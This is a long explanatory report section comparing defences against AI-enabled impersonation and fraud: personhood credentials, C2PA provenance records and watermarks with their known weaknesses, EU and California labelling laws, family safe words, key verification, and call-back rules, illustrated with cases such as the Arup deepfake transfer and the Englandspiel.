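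Most participants trusted governments most as issuers, then non-profit organisations, and unsupervised companies least. Government documents were also the most popular evidence for every use except social media and chatbots. For chatbots, participants preferred phone numbers, which Adler and colleagues reject because people can get so many. One participant did not want a government credential for social media and saw it as another layer of surveillance.

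Their design preferences conflicted. Some wanted credentials that expired after a set time and stored no personal details. One asked for "the freedom to be verified without being exposed." Five suggested repeated fingerprint or face checks, or random re-authentication, to stop people from sharing or selling credentials. These measures could require an issuer to keep more data. They also disagreed about whether there should be one issuer or several.

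The study cannot show how common these views are. The participants were mostly young and highly educated, 65% had a background in technology, and none tried a working system. Four of the six discussions were about banks, clinics, government offices and employers, which usually need to know who someone is, so proof of personhood alone would not be enough. Some of the answers are therefore probably about identity checks in general.

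### Several issuers raise the limit

Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers, so that no single issuer controls who can take part online. But the limit applies to each issuer separately. If a second issuer signs a different secret for Nadia, say 9, her phone can also produce the pseudonym 18 at the forum, because 3⁹ leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23. The forum's software cannot link 18 to her first pseudonym, 13.

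In general, if issuer i allows each person kᵢ identities, the most that one person can have at a service is the sum over all the issuers it accepts:

N ≤ k₁ + k₂ + k₃ + …

If a forum accepts credentials from three issuers, and each issuer gives each person one credential, a person can open up to three accounts. Even one dishonest issuer removes that limit, because it can create any number of credentials.

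Adler and colleagues reply that three accounts are much less dangerous than 100. A service can also choose issuers that serve different populations, such as two states that each require residence. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could check with each other whether someone has already used it, although they would need a way to do so privately.

Three accounts per person are probably few enough to control spam. They are a bigger problem in a close online vote, where someone with three credentials could vote three times.

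### Selling and lending credentials

A credential shows that a real person obtained it, but not that the same person is using it now. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) argues more generally that systems such as World's work as promised only to the extent that people cannot resell or share credentials and automated agents cannot generate them.

This has already happened on Idena. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) follows the system from its launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022. Idena verified human beings, but hidden pools of accounts soon formed. Some pools were cooperative, but "puppeteers" controlled most and, at best, paid the members to keep proving they were unique. Idena had its own cryptocurrency, so puppeteers may have had more reason to collect accounts there than on a discussion forum.

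Adler and colleagues expect the limit to make this trade expensive. Someone who wants 10,000 fake accounts has to find 10,000 willing holders, and people may ask a high price for the only credential they can get. If holders charged $2 a month each, the accounts would cost $20,000 a month. That might deter an ordinary spammer, but probably not a government or a well-funded campaign.

The limit on accounts per credential matters as much as the limit on credentials. Adler and colleagues predict that if one credential could open any number of accounts at a service, "authentication farms" would appear, in which people pass the check and hand the accounts to bots. A similar market already exists for CAPTCHAs, which people were solving for as little as a dollar per thousand by 2010, according to Porcelli.

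The argument about price is weaker when people rent out their place at one service instead of selling the whole credential. Suppose Nadia never uses the forum. A spammer could forward the forum's request to her phone, which would produce the proof without revealing her secret. She would give up an account she did not want and keep her place at the marketplace. Even if the forum banned her, the marketplace's operator would never find out, because nobody can link her pseudonyms.

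Regular checks and short expiry dates help against theft, since a stolen credential soon stops working. They help much less against rental, because the real holder can pass the check each time, as Idena's paid members did. Services can limit the damage by allowing one account per credential and banning that account after abuse, so that whoever rented the credential has to find another person to rent from.

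### Real people who post machine-written text

Nadia can also open an account honestly and fill it with AI-written posts. The forum would see the same pseudonym and valid proof. Porcelli writes that a proof of personhood "says nothing about content".

Adler and colleagues accept this, but reply that the credential limits the scale of deception. A fraudster can hand one verified dating profile to a chatbot, but would need hundreds of credentials to run hundreds of verified profiles. Someone who posts AI-written lies from a single account also has no crowd of seemingly independent accounts to spread them. Staff at a service that forbids automated posting still have to look for signs of it, such as an account that is active at all hours.

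This reply is convincing for harms that depend on many accounts, such as fake grassroots campaigns, but less so for a single popular account that misleads a large audience. A "verified person" label could make matters worse if readers took it to mean a person had written the post.

It is also an advantage that the credential doesn't assess content. Adler and colleagues describe a man who, after an illness, speaks through an AI copy of his own voice. Customer service systems flag his calls as fake, but a personhood credential could show that a real person was calling.

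### A call from a supposed child

A mother who hears her daughter crying on the phone needs to know who is calling, but a personhood credential deliberately hides its holder's identity. If her phone required proof of personhood for every call, her daughter would pass, but so would a swindler using his own credential and a cloned voice. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a service cannot use the credential alone to check whether someone is using their own likeness or another person's.

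The mother's phone could store her daughter's pseudonym and recognise it on later calls, but the two women would first have to establish that the pseudonym belonged to the daughter, as they would with a public key. Limiting each person to one credential would not help them establish this.

Personhood credentials might still reduce the number of such calls. A messaging service that allowed each person only one or two accounts could keep a banned swindler from returning under a new name, and make it harder for him to contact thousands of families at once. The limit would do less to stop a swindler who calls one family at a time, because he needs only one account.

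## The case for recording where media came from

Someone watching a video of a minister can't check it by asking for a safe word, and proof that a real person posted it doesn't show that the minister said those words. A detector might help, but its developers have to keep up with every new generator. Supporters of content provenance would rather mark genuine media than try to detect fakes. Whoever makes a genuine recording signs it when they make it, and anyone can check the signature later, however convincing fakes have become.

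The Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) predicts that synthetic media will eventually outnumber authentic media, and makes "certifying reality itself" a priority. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, the coalition behind the main provenance standard, but the report openly discusses the standard's weaknesses.

A news agency has good reason to sign its pictures, but a forger has no reason to label his as fake. An impostor can copy the agency's logo onto a fake but can't sign it as the agency without the agency's private key. Signing also benefits the agency before other publishers adopt it, because the agency's audience can check its work. France Télévisions already signs its daily news broadcasts, according to the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC, 2026), which sets technical standards for news media.

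### What a record contains

A Content Credentials record, which engineers call a manifest, is a block of data that usually travels inside the media file. C2PA (2025) describes these main parts:

- Assertions are statements about the file. Every record must list actions, such as "created", "edited" or "published". Others can give a place, a date or the software used.
- A hard binding is an assertion that ties the record to one exact file. It contains a hash, a short digest that changes if anyone alters the file. Every record must have one.
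- Ingredients are links to earlier material. They can be the version that someone edited, a clip within a longer video, or the prompt that someone gave to an AI system.
- The claim connects all these assertions to the signer, and a digital signature protects it.
- A certificate links the signer's public key to a named product or organisation. An outside authority can add a time stamp to show that the signature existed by a certain moment.

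Anyone can make a certificate with free software, so a valid signature is of little use unless the checking software can identify the signer. C2PA therefore publishes a trust list of the certificate authorities it accepts. Companies that want their cameras or editing programs to sign under this list must go through C2PA's conformance programme. The signature normally belongs to the camera or program, but a publisher can add its own identity in a separately signed statement.

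### One photograph from camera to reader

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flood, and the picture has only four pixels, with brightness values of 12, 7, 30 and 5. The camera computes a toy hash by multiplying these values by 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively, adding the results and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33. The sum is 12 + 14 + 90 + 20 = 136, so the digest is 4. The camera has the toy RSA key pair from earlier, with public key (3, 33) and private key 7.

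1. The camera writes a record with the action "created", a statement that the picture came from a camera, and the digest 4. It signs the digest, which gives 16.
2. A newspaper's picture editor opens the file. Her software computes the digest, gets 4, and cubes the signature to get 4,096, which also leaves 4. The picture has not changed since the camera signed it.
3. She brightens every pixel by 2. The values are now 14, 9, 32 and 7, and the digest is 24. Her software writes a second record with the action "edited" and the new digest, lists the camera's version as an ingredient, and signs with its own key.
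4. The newspaper publishes the file. A reader's software checks the latest signature and digest, looks for the certificate's issuer on the trust list, and shows the history back to the camera.

Now suppose someone had changed one pixel of the camera's picture from 30 to 31 before the editor opened it. The sum would be 139 and the digest 7, but the signature would still yield 4, so her software would report that the file had changed. A forger without the camera's key could not produce 28, the signature for 7.

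Unlike a real hash, the toy one makes it easy to change the pixels without changing the digest. For example, raising the first pixel by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the digest at 4. A real signature also covers the other assertions, so changing "edited" to "created" would invalidate it.

The check does not distinguish a forger's change from a harmless one. Websites routinely shrink and recompress photographs, which alters the file and invalidates the record unless the site's software signs each new version. IPTC therefore tells publishers to sign every size of an image they serve.

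Publishers may also break the chain on purpose. A camera's record can expose where a photographer was standing, and few tools can yet remove such details while keeping the rest. IPTC recommends that publishers remove all earlier records and attach a new one containing only what they are willing to vouch for. This protects sources, but readers can no longer check the camera's signature and have to trust the publisher instead.

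### Recovering a stripped record

Many platforms and editing tools delete the provenance record when they process a file. C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the record in an online database and use a watermark or fingerprint to find it.

A watermark can encode a number in tiny changes to the pixels or sound. Software reads the number and looks up the matching record. A fingerprint requires no change to the file. Software computes a rough digest of the picture, for example from a small, blurred copy, and searches the database for a similar digest. This digest should stay much the same after recompression, unlike the hash in a hard binding.

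Neither method gives the guarantee that a signature does. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) used a 256-bit watermark and counted it as present if software recovered at least 192 of the bits (75%). Images without a watermark matched 50.2% of the bits on average, about what chance would produce. If each bit were a fair coin toss, an unmarked image would reach 192 matches less than once in a million billion tries, so accidental matches are not the main concern with such a watermark.

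Deliberate attacks are a bigger problem. Young and colleagues cite methods that remove watermarks almost perfectly with little loss of quality. An attacker may also copy a watermark onto a picture that should not have it. If the public can use a detector freely, an attacker can keep adjusting a picture until the detector stops finding the mark. IPTC warns that anyone can reverse-engineer a published watermarking method, whereas companies can publish a signature scheme without weakening it. Adobe's TrustMark is open, so it protects only against accidental loss.

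| | Signed record | Watermark | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it is | In the file or stored separately | In the pixels or sound | In a database |
| After recompression | No longer valid | Usually readable | Usually still similar |
| What a match shows | This is exactly the file that the signer signed | Somebody put this mark here | The file resembles one in the database |
| How an attacker can misuse it | Sign a false statement or steal a key | Remove or copy the mark | Alter a picture to avoid or cause a match |

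Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results from the three methods and found that only 20 justified high confidence. In each of those, either the file still had a valid record, or a watermark led to a stored record whose hash matched the file exactly. If a social media site recompresses a picture, a watermark can still lead to the original record, but the hash will not match, so the software cannot determine whether someone only recompressed the picture or also removed a person from it. Young and colleagues would show such weak matches to investigators but not to the public. C2PA likewise recommends that a person review any record found by fingerprint.

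### Few pictures carry a record

Provenance records are still rare on the web. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports a crawl in which 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%, had one by July 2026, up from 0.09% in May. Thirteen of the 15 were valid. Of the other two, one file had changed after signing and one had an expired certificate.

These few records do little to support the case for marking genuine media. OpenAI had signed six of the images, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. None had a camera maker's signature on its current record, and the four IPTC images were on IPTC's own website. The crawl shows how seldom a reader could check a record, but not how many photographers sign their work, because a website may have removed a record before the crawler collected the image.

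Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony have released cameras that create provenance records, and Google has added the feature to its Pixel phones. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft attach these records to AI-generated media. But Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey of AI image generators in which only 18% used labels of this kind and 38% had adequate watermarks.

What viewers see depends on the platform. IPTC described these practices in July 2026:

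- LinkedIn displays a small "cr" icon on images and videos with valid records, and people can click it for details. But it strips the record from the image it displays, so nobody can download that image and check it independently.
- TikTok reads records when people upload files, and automatically labels those that an AI system made.
- YouTube uses records to mark videos as made with a camera.

Elsewhere, people generally see no provenance information unless they install a browser extension or upload the file to a checking site. Young and colleagues find that platforms display provenance in very different ways, which makes it hard for people to learn what a label means. They recommend that platforms let people download the complete record, including where somebody edited the picture.

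### Labelling duties in Europe and California

New laws may make marks more common, though mostly on AI-generated media. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date. Providers of older systems had until 2 December to comply, so the duty now covers both. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, people who use AI to make deepfakes got no extra time and have had to disclose them since August. Young and colleagues put the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

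The Act does not require a specific technology. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) introduces a voluntary code with practical steps for complying with the Act. IPTC says the code recommends using a signed record and a watermark together.

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August. It requires AI providers to put hidden marks in generated images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and publish a free detection tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). At first it covered only services with more than a million monthly users. On 30 September, another law, SB 1000, removed that threshold and revised many of the duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

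Amendments that California passed in 2025 extend its rules beyond AI providers. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must look for provenance data and show it to users. According to the National Law Review, these platforms include social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. For cameras, phones and voice recorders made from 1 January 2028, manufacturers must offer buyers the option of marking what the devices record. This last requirement is the closest to the original idea of marking genuine media at the source.

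As it stood in January 2026, the California act required marks to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. Young and colleagues object that novices can erase visible marks and experts can erase hidden ones. They also worry that platforms will display ordinary photo data, which anyone can edit, as if it were as reliable as a signed record.

### A valid record on an AI-generated picture

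A signature protects a statement from later changes, but the statement may have been misleading from the start. Nemecek and colleagues demonstrated this with 500 AI-generated pictures. They watermarked each picture as AI-generated, then attached one of two signed records.

The honest record contained the action "created", named the AI model and gave the source type as AI-generated. The misleading record contained the action "edited", named a fictitious photo editor and left out the source type. Both had valid signatures. Nemecek and colleagues uploaded one of the pictures to the public Content Credentials checking site, which did not test for the watermark. The site showed the picture as AI-generated with the honest record and as edited by a person with the misleading one.

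They then tested a combined check. It reads both the record and the watermark, and raises an alarm if a valid record does not disclose AI but the watermark does. They ran it on 3,500 images, in seven sets of 500:

- pictures with neither a watermark nor a record
- pictures with only a watermark
- watermarked pictures with the honest record
- watermarked pictures with the misleading record
- three more sets with the misleading record, which they had first compressed, cropped or degraded as a screenshot would be

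The check sorted every image correctly. Even in the altered sets, software recovered at least 90.2% of the watermark's bits from every picture. The perfect score mainly shows that this watermark survives ordinary handling, because once the software has read the watermark and the record correctly, it only has to compare them. Nemecek and colleagues used only one watermarking method and did not try to remove the mark. If an attacker removed it, only the misleading record would remain, and the combined check would accept the picture.

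The researchers also signed the records with a certificate they had made themselves, and the checking site showed a warning that the issuer was not recognised. They argue that a forger could avoid this warning by lightly editing an AI picture in a trusted program such as Photoshop, but they did not test this. They say the standard permits leaving out the source type. C2PA's implementation guidance requires one for newly created content, but the misleading records listed only an edit.

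An attacker can also discredit a real photograph. Young and colleagues describe one who takes a genuine news photograph and uses an AI tool to make a trivial change, such as filling in a patch of sky. The tool accurately records that AI altered the picture, but if a website reduces this record to an "AI" label, viewers may dismiss a real event as fake. Showing the original picture and the edited area would let them judge for themselves. The combined check could also make an honest photographer look like a forger if someone copied an AI watermark onto a signed photograph.

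### Weaknesses in the standard and its software

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) analyses version 2.2 of the C2PA standard, several programs that check records, and the conformance programme. It includes a formal analysis of the protocol, which uses mathematics to search for sequences of messages that an attacker could exploit. The paper concludes that C2PA does not achieve even its own two security goals: revealing tampering with a record and revealing tampering with the protected parts of a file.

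One flaw is that an attacker can replace a record's time stamp without invalidating the record. After a camera signs a record, a time-stamp authority signs a statement that the camera's signature existed at, say, noon on Monday. Nothing the camera signed refers to that statement, so an attacker can remove it and attach another. Because an honest authority certifies only the present time, the attacker can make an old photograph look new more easily than the reverse. For example, the attacker could pass off a photograph of last year's flood as one taken today.

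They found other problems:

- The standard doesn't require software to check whether a certificate has been withdrawn. Some approved programs accept signatures from keys that are known to be compromised.
- Approved programs can disagree. Adobe's checker accepted an AI picture that someone had signed with a Nikon camera, while another approved checker rejected it.
- A signature need not cover the whole file. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves the location unprotected so that people can remove it for privacy. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in one photograph, and an approved checker displayed the false one without a warning.
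- Records can expire. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.
- The conformance programme relies largely on companies' own reports and does not examine their source code.

Golaszewski and colleagues still call C2PA a promising idea but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. They say the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard, from January 2026, incorporate some of their suggestions. Version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their concerns.

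### How the standard's supporters reply

C2PA published its main reply to critics in September 2025, before either of these papers appeared. It points out that Content Credentials show only that the record is intact and comes from a signer on the trust list, not whether a statement is true. On this view, the misleading records come from a dishonest signer, and the remedy is to keep such signers off the list.

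C2PA also defends its technical choices, noting that web browsers and PDF documents have used the same kind of certificates for decades. Signers can include proof that a certificate was good when they signed, and can add a time stamp before it expires to keep the record valid afterwards. C2PA attributes failures in particular products to poor implementation, which the conformance programme is meant to catch.

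In July 2026, IPTC accepted that early versions had problems but said they had been fixed, for example by requiring secure time stamps. It also cited reviews by NIST and by the cybersecurity agencies of five countries.

These replies answer the complaint that a record can contain false statements, since C2PA never promised that records would be true. They answer the security analysis less well. Requiring a time stamp does not stop someone from replacing it unless the signed data also refers to it. A forger with a stolen key can leave out the optional proof that the certificate is still valid. When two approved programs disagree about the same file, the viewer cannot tell which one implements the standard correctly. Most of these flaws look repairable, however, and Golaszewski and colleagues propose specific fixes, including compulsory checks for withdrawn certificates and signatures that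 cover the entire file.

### What a valid or missing record shows

Even with flawless software, a valid record supports only what its signer stated. If a camera's record lists a place and time, a viewer who trusts the camera has evidence of where and when it took the picture. The scene could still be staged, or the caption false. Someone could also photograph an AI-generated picture on a screen, and the camera would correctly record that it had taken a photograph.

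At present, a missing record is almost no evidence that a picture is fake. Suppose a fraction p of pictures are fake, no fake has a valid record, and a fraction a of genuine pictures have one. The chance that a picture without a valid record is fake is then p ÷ [p + (1 − p)(1 − a)].

| Share of pictures that are fake | Chance of a fake if 0.22% of genuine pictures have records | Chance of a fake if 90% do |
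|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.06% | 91% |
| 1% | 1.002% | 9% |

Few pictures have a record today, so the absence of one barely changes the odds that a picture is fake. IPTC hopes that a missing record will one day be a warning sign, and it would be if most genuine pictures had records. Even then, where fakes are rare, most pictures without a record would be genuine. Young and colleagues worry that viewers might learn to dismiss footage from people who film human rights abuses on phones that cannot sign it.

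Provenance records are little help in a live call between relatives. C2PA has published rules for signing live streams, but IPTC reported in July 2026 that no working service used them yet. Even if phones signed the sound of a call, a swindler could play a cloned voice through a loudspeaker beside an ordinary phone, and the phone would correctly record that the sound came through its microphone. A mother would learn more if her daughter's phone signed a fresh challenge, which requires no record of how the sound was made.

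## Whether people carry out the protocol under pressure

A safe word protects a mother only if she has agreed on one, remembers to ask for it, and hangs up when the caller can't give it. Supporters of shared secrets trust people to do all this even when they believe a child is in danger. Supporters of keys and fixed procedures don't, so they would rather have a device do the check, or have people follow a rule that covers every urgent request for money, however genuine the caller sounds.

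### How many families have agreed on a word

In recent surveys by banks and a security firm, between 13% and 27% of people had a family code word. CommBank's *How good are Australians at spotting an AI-powered deepfake scam?* (2026) gives the Australian figure. Recamara (2026), in *Canadians brace for ‘impossible to detect’ scams as AI raises fraud fears*, reports a poll by the Canadian bank RBC. Malwarebytes' *Face Value* (2026) covers the United States, Britain, Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

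| Sponsor | People surveyed | Have a family code word |
|---|---|---|
| CommBank | 1,988 Australians, September 2025 | 20% |
| RBC | More than 1,500 Canadians, published March 2026 | 27% |
| Malwarebytes | 1,500 adults in five countries, March 2026 | 18% or 13% |

The last row has two figures because the report gives 18%, while a press release from Malwarebytes (2026) about the same survey gives 13%.

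Most people without a safe word are probably open to having one. In the Australian survey, 74% agreed that they should set one up with their loved ones, nearly four times as many as had done so. The published results don't show how many families could still remember their word or had ever asked for it on a call.

It is also unclear how often families need a safe phrase. Starling Bank, a British bank that launched its *Safe Phrases* campaign in 2024, found that 28% of British adults believed someone had targeted them with a cloned voice in the past year. Yet Starling says on the campaign page that its customers have not reported the problem. Some respondents may have counted ordinary scam calls, since few people can tell whether a voice was cloned.

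### Thinking to ask

LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025), in *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, describe focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94 in the north-eastern United States. Many already had family code words and considered them strong protection. But as the paper points out, people have to suspect a call before they ask for the word, and a better fake arouses less suspicion. Xavier cites a 2024 study by Barrington and colleagues in which listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time.

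Fear makes it even harder to ask callers to prove who they are. According to Scientific American, Jennifer DeStefano, an Arizona mother who received a fake kidnapping call in 2023, testified that people almost never stop a distressed relative to check who they are. The scam against her fell through because she learned that her daughter was safe, not because the caller failed a test.

One woman in the focus groups did catch an impostor with a question. When she asked a caller for his name, he replied, "grandma, you don't know my name?" She said she had three grandsons and asked which one he was, and he hung up. The question was ordinary enough that she could have asked a real grandson without accusing him of anything. A family might get the same benefit by asking for the safe word on every call about money, so that nobody has to decide whether a call is suspicious.

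Some families rehearse their code words. The Spokesman-Review's *Should you have a family ‘safe word’ against AI voice-spoofing scams?* describes Dan Woods, a security executive and former police officer, who practises with his daughters. One possible prompt, "What did you do with the wand?", refers to a game in which his five-year-old turned him into a puppy. Woods calls himself "a little over the top" about safety, and few parents are likely to practise as much.

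### Giving the word away

People who remember their safe word may still say it before the caller does. In December 2024 Eva Velasquez, head of the Identity Theft Resource Center, told CBS News about a couple of incidents in which the victim said the word first (*AI voice scams are on the rise. Here's how to protect yourself*). She also described how a scammer might get a grandparent to do this. The scammer calls pretending to be a grandchild in jail who is too upset to remember the family password, and the grandparent supplies it out of kindness.

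A couple of incidents can't show how common the mistake is, but they suggest that a family should agree on what to say when a caller can't give the safe word, as well as on the word. "Don't worry, I'll ring you back" is kind enough to say to a real grandchild and gives an impostor no information.

### What nobody has tested

No published trial appears to have measured whether families with safe words lose less money to scams. Laboratory studies of scam calls have looked at other questions; Bhatti and colleagues, for example, asked people whether a voice was human, but not whether they would have checked who was speaking.

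The experiment in *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) comes closer to a real call. Three groups watched a five-stage simulation of a phone scam, one without help and the other two with different AI-generated warnings. Participants said whether they thought the call was a scam and whether they would end it. But they had read beforehand that they might see either a scam or a genuine notice from a prosecutor, which gave them a reason for suspicion that real victims lack. They also had no relative in apparent danger and no secret to ask for.

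Without a trial, a rough calculation can at least show which step matters most. Suppose that 20% of families have a safe word, as in the Australian survey, that 50% of those ask for it during a scam call, and that 90% of those who ask neither give it away nor accept an excuse. The word then stops 9% of the scams that would otherwise succeed (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9). A longer word would barely change that figure, because hardly any scammers succeed by guessing. If every family with a word asked for it, the figure would double to 18%, and if every family also had a word, it would be 90%.

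### Comparing security codes in messaging apps

Researchers have tested far more thoroughly whether people can compare the codes that reveal a substituted key. In an early test of Signal, 21 of 28 computer science students failed to verify the other person's key, according to *Performance and Usability of Visual and Verbal Verification of Word-based Key Fingerprints* (2021).

*Is that you, Alice?* (Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues, 2017) tested 36 pairs of people on WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger. In one phase, the researchers told participants about possible threats and asked them to make sure they were talking to the right person. Participants found and completed the code comparison in only 14% of attempts. In the other phase, the researchers also explained that the comparison was important. The success rate rose to 79%, but participants still needed about 11 minutes to find the feature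 and finish.

In *Action Needed! Helping Users Find and Complete the Authentication Ceremony in Signal*, the same group (Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues) then redesigned Signal to add prompts and simplify the comparison. In a test with 30 pairs, people finished faster, but many remained unsure what the check was for. This uncertainty matters when a warning later appears and they have to decide whether to take it seriously.

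People who complete a comparison can still miss a false code. *On the Pitfalls of End-to-End Encrypted Communications* (2017) describes an experiment in which an examiner gave participants correct codes in some trials and wrong ones in others. When the two people comparing codes were in different places, participants using most methods accepted many wrong codes and rejected many correct ones. They did better side by side. Turner, Shahandashti and Petrie (2023), in *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability*, tested 162 people and found that they accepted false codes more often as the codes grew longer, especially when the false code closely resembled the real one.

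Software can do part of the work of checking keys. In *I Don't Even Have to Bother Them!* (Vaziripour, Howard and colleagues, 2019), 42 people tried a version of Signal that checked keys through social media accounts. They found it quick and convenient, though some distrusted the social media companies. Haring, Tiefenau and colleagues (2024) tested a similar method under attack. Participants played whistleblowers who had to verify journalists before contacting them, while a hostile government tried to pose as the journalists. The government caught three of nine participants in a pilot study, but only one of 18 after the researchers improved the interface.

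These groups are small, and laboratory volunteers have little to lose, but people with much more at stake can also neglect the check. In November 2018 the Dutch police announced that they had decrypted 258,000 messages from IronChat, an encrypted app popular with criminals. Dutch journalists concluded that the police had most likely replaced the users' keys. Users could have detected the replacement by comparing codes.

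The studies support the case for automatic key logs, which WhatsApp, Apple and Signal have since introduced. They do not show that safe words are as hard to use as key comparison. Saying a safe word takes a second and requires no menu. But somebody has to remember it during a crisis, whereas a family can compare keys once, at a calm moment.

### The missing security checks of the Englandspiel

A check that works can also fail to protect anyone if the person who receives the result explains it away. During the Second World War, Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE) sent agents with radios into the occupied Netherlands. Each radio operator had a security check, typically a deliberate mistake at an agreed place in every message. If the mistake was missing, London was supposed to conclude that the Germans had captured the operator.

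German counter-intelligence arrested one operator, Huub Lauwers, in The Hague in March 1942 and made him continue transmitting. His security check was a deliberate error at every sixteenth letter. He persuaded his captors that the check was a misspelling of the word "stop" and sent their messages without the real check, as the protocol required. He expected London to notice that it was missing.

SOE in London kept replying, and for more than a year it told the Germans where and when it would drop more agents. German reception parties waited for them on the ground. The Germans captured more than 50 agents in this operation, which they called the Englandspiel, or "England game". Most of them died, many at the Mauthausen concentration camp in September 1944. SOE stopped trusting the radio traffic only after two prisoners, Pieter Dourlein and Ben Ubbink, escaped in August 1943 and reached Switzerland.

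SOE's staff had an innocent explanation for the missing checks, because often an operator had just forgotten the check or a weak signal had garbled the message. They also wanted their network to be real, since they had worked on it for months. Leo Marks, who was in charge of SOE's codes, noticed that the Dutch agents almost never made the coding mistakes that left messages unreadable, though agents working in fear of arrest regularly did. He suspected that the Dutch agents were coding in safety, under German supervision, but his superiors kept sending agents.

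A mother who hears the wrong word may assume that her daughter is too frightened to think, just as SOE's staff assumed that Lauwers was careless. Families can avoid this mistake by deciding beforehand what to do after a failed check, leaving no room for judgement. If the mother doesn't hear the right word, she always calls back, even if she feels certain that she knows the reason.

### Checking the request instead of the person

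Other advice tells people to focus on what the caller wants instead of judging who is calling. Friends Against Scams, a scheme run by Britain's National Trading Standards, summarises this as "judge the request, not how real it looks". Its warning signs are urgency, secrecy, pressure not to check, and a request for money, personal details, codes or images. Even a perfect voice clone doesn't hide these signs, because the scammer still has to ask for something to get paid.

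Its supporters turn the principle into rules that people can follow without deciding whether they trust the caller:

- Call back on a number already on file, never one that the caller supplies.
- Wait. Friends Against Scams suggests that no urgent request for money should get an answer within the hour.
- Have a second person approve any payment above a set amount.
- Refuse to act on a request that has arrived through only one channel. An emailed invoice needs a phone call, and a phone call needs a message or a meeting.

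The main advantage of these rules is that the request triggers them, whether or not it seems suspicious. A finance worker who must ring back before every large transfer does so even when the voice sounds perfect. Xavier likewise proposes that people treat everything they see or hear as possibly fake until they have verified it. The rules also help when authentication correctly identifies the daughter but a swindler has tricked her into asking for money, because an hour's delay gives somebody time to discover the deception.

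Like safe words, the rules protect only those who follow them. In the Australian survey, only 55% of small businesses had cross-checked a supplier's payment details in the previous six months. More people appear to have adopted the practice of calling their bank back. Credit One Bank's *AI financial scams have already reached 2 out of 5 US consumers* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 American adults in which nearly half said they would not trust any message from their bank until they had called it back on a known number. They may act differently when a caller tells them that their savings are disappearing.

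The two schools partly agree. Friends Against Scams also recommends a family code word and puts it first on its list of things to set up. The schools differ over what should happen when the caller sounds genuine and nobody has thought to ask for the code word.

### Which step would have stopped the loss

In January 2024, a finance worker at Arup in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. After a video call with fake colleagues, the worker made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million to five bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

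The worker in this case was suspicious, but accepted a test that the swindlers had arranged, with every other participant on their side. Calling the chief financial officer on a number from the company's own directory would very probably have ended the fraud before the first transfer. So would a personal question like the one that saved Ferrari, though the worker would have had to challenge a senior executive in front of what looked like a room full of colleagues. A rule that requires a call back is easier on a junior employee, who can give the rule as the reason for checking.

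A second approver would have helped only if they checked independently. Suppose each of two employees has a 30% chance of believing a particular fraud. Both will believe it 9% of the time if they judge separately, but close to 30% of the time if the second trusts the first or joins the same video call. The Arup worker no longer had doubts, and so had no reason to use a delay to check the request. A delay would have helped mainly by giving someone else a chance to see the 15 payments, which averaged more than HK$13 million each.

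The same steps apply in a family. In a 2026 case described in TechRadar's *WhatsApp scam costs Hong Kong man $1.27 million*, a man received a WhatsApp voice message in what sounded like his father's voice, asking for an urgent transfer of HK$1 million. He eventually lost HK$10 million.

A code word could have stopped this fraud, as TechRadar's headline suggests, if the son had replied by asking for it. Asking is easier after a voice message than during a live call, because nobody is crying on the line and the listener can take as long as he likes. Calling his father on an ordinary telephone number, or visiting him, would have worked without any preparation. The son would have had to avoid WhatsApp in case the swindlers controlled the account. Even after the first payment, speaking to his father before sending more would have saved him up to HK$9 million.

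Code words don't help against bank impersonation, another common fraud. A resident of Nanaimo, in Canada, lost about $24,000 to people posing as RBC's fraud department, according to Nanaimo RCMP's *RCMP warns of bank-impersonation fraud scheme* (2026). The calls and texts seemed to come from an official RBC number, and some of the texts contained security codes. The victim had no shared secret with the bank's staff, and the displayed number made the callers seem genuine. Hanging up and dialling the number on a bank card would have exposed them. CommBank customers can also check a caller by asking them to trigger a security message in the bank's app.

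### When a call back fails

Dialling the right number does not guarantee reaching the right person. On some landlines, the connection stays open until the person who made the call hangs up. A scammer who called the victim can stay on the line, play a dialling tone, and answer when the victim tries to ring the bank. Friends Against Scams therefore advises using a different phone if possible, or waiting a few minutes first. An attacker who has moved a relative's number to his own SIM card will receive calls meant for that relative. Ringing a second relative helps, because the attacker would have to control both numbers.

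Participants in focus groups held by LaRubbio and colleagues relied heavily on contacting family members, but some said this would be useless if they could not get through immediately. Scammers can call when a relative is unreachable, for example while a daughter is on a flight she has announced online. A family without a safe word then has to risk either sending money to an impostor or refusing to help their daughter.

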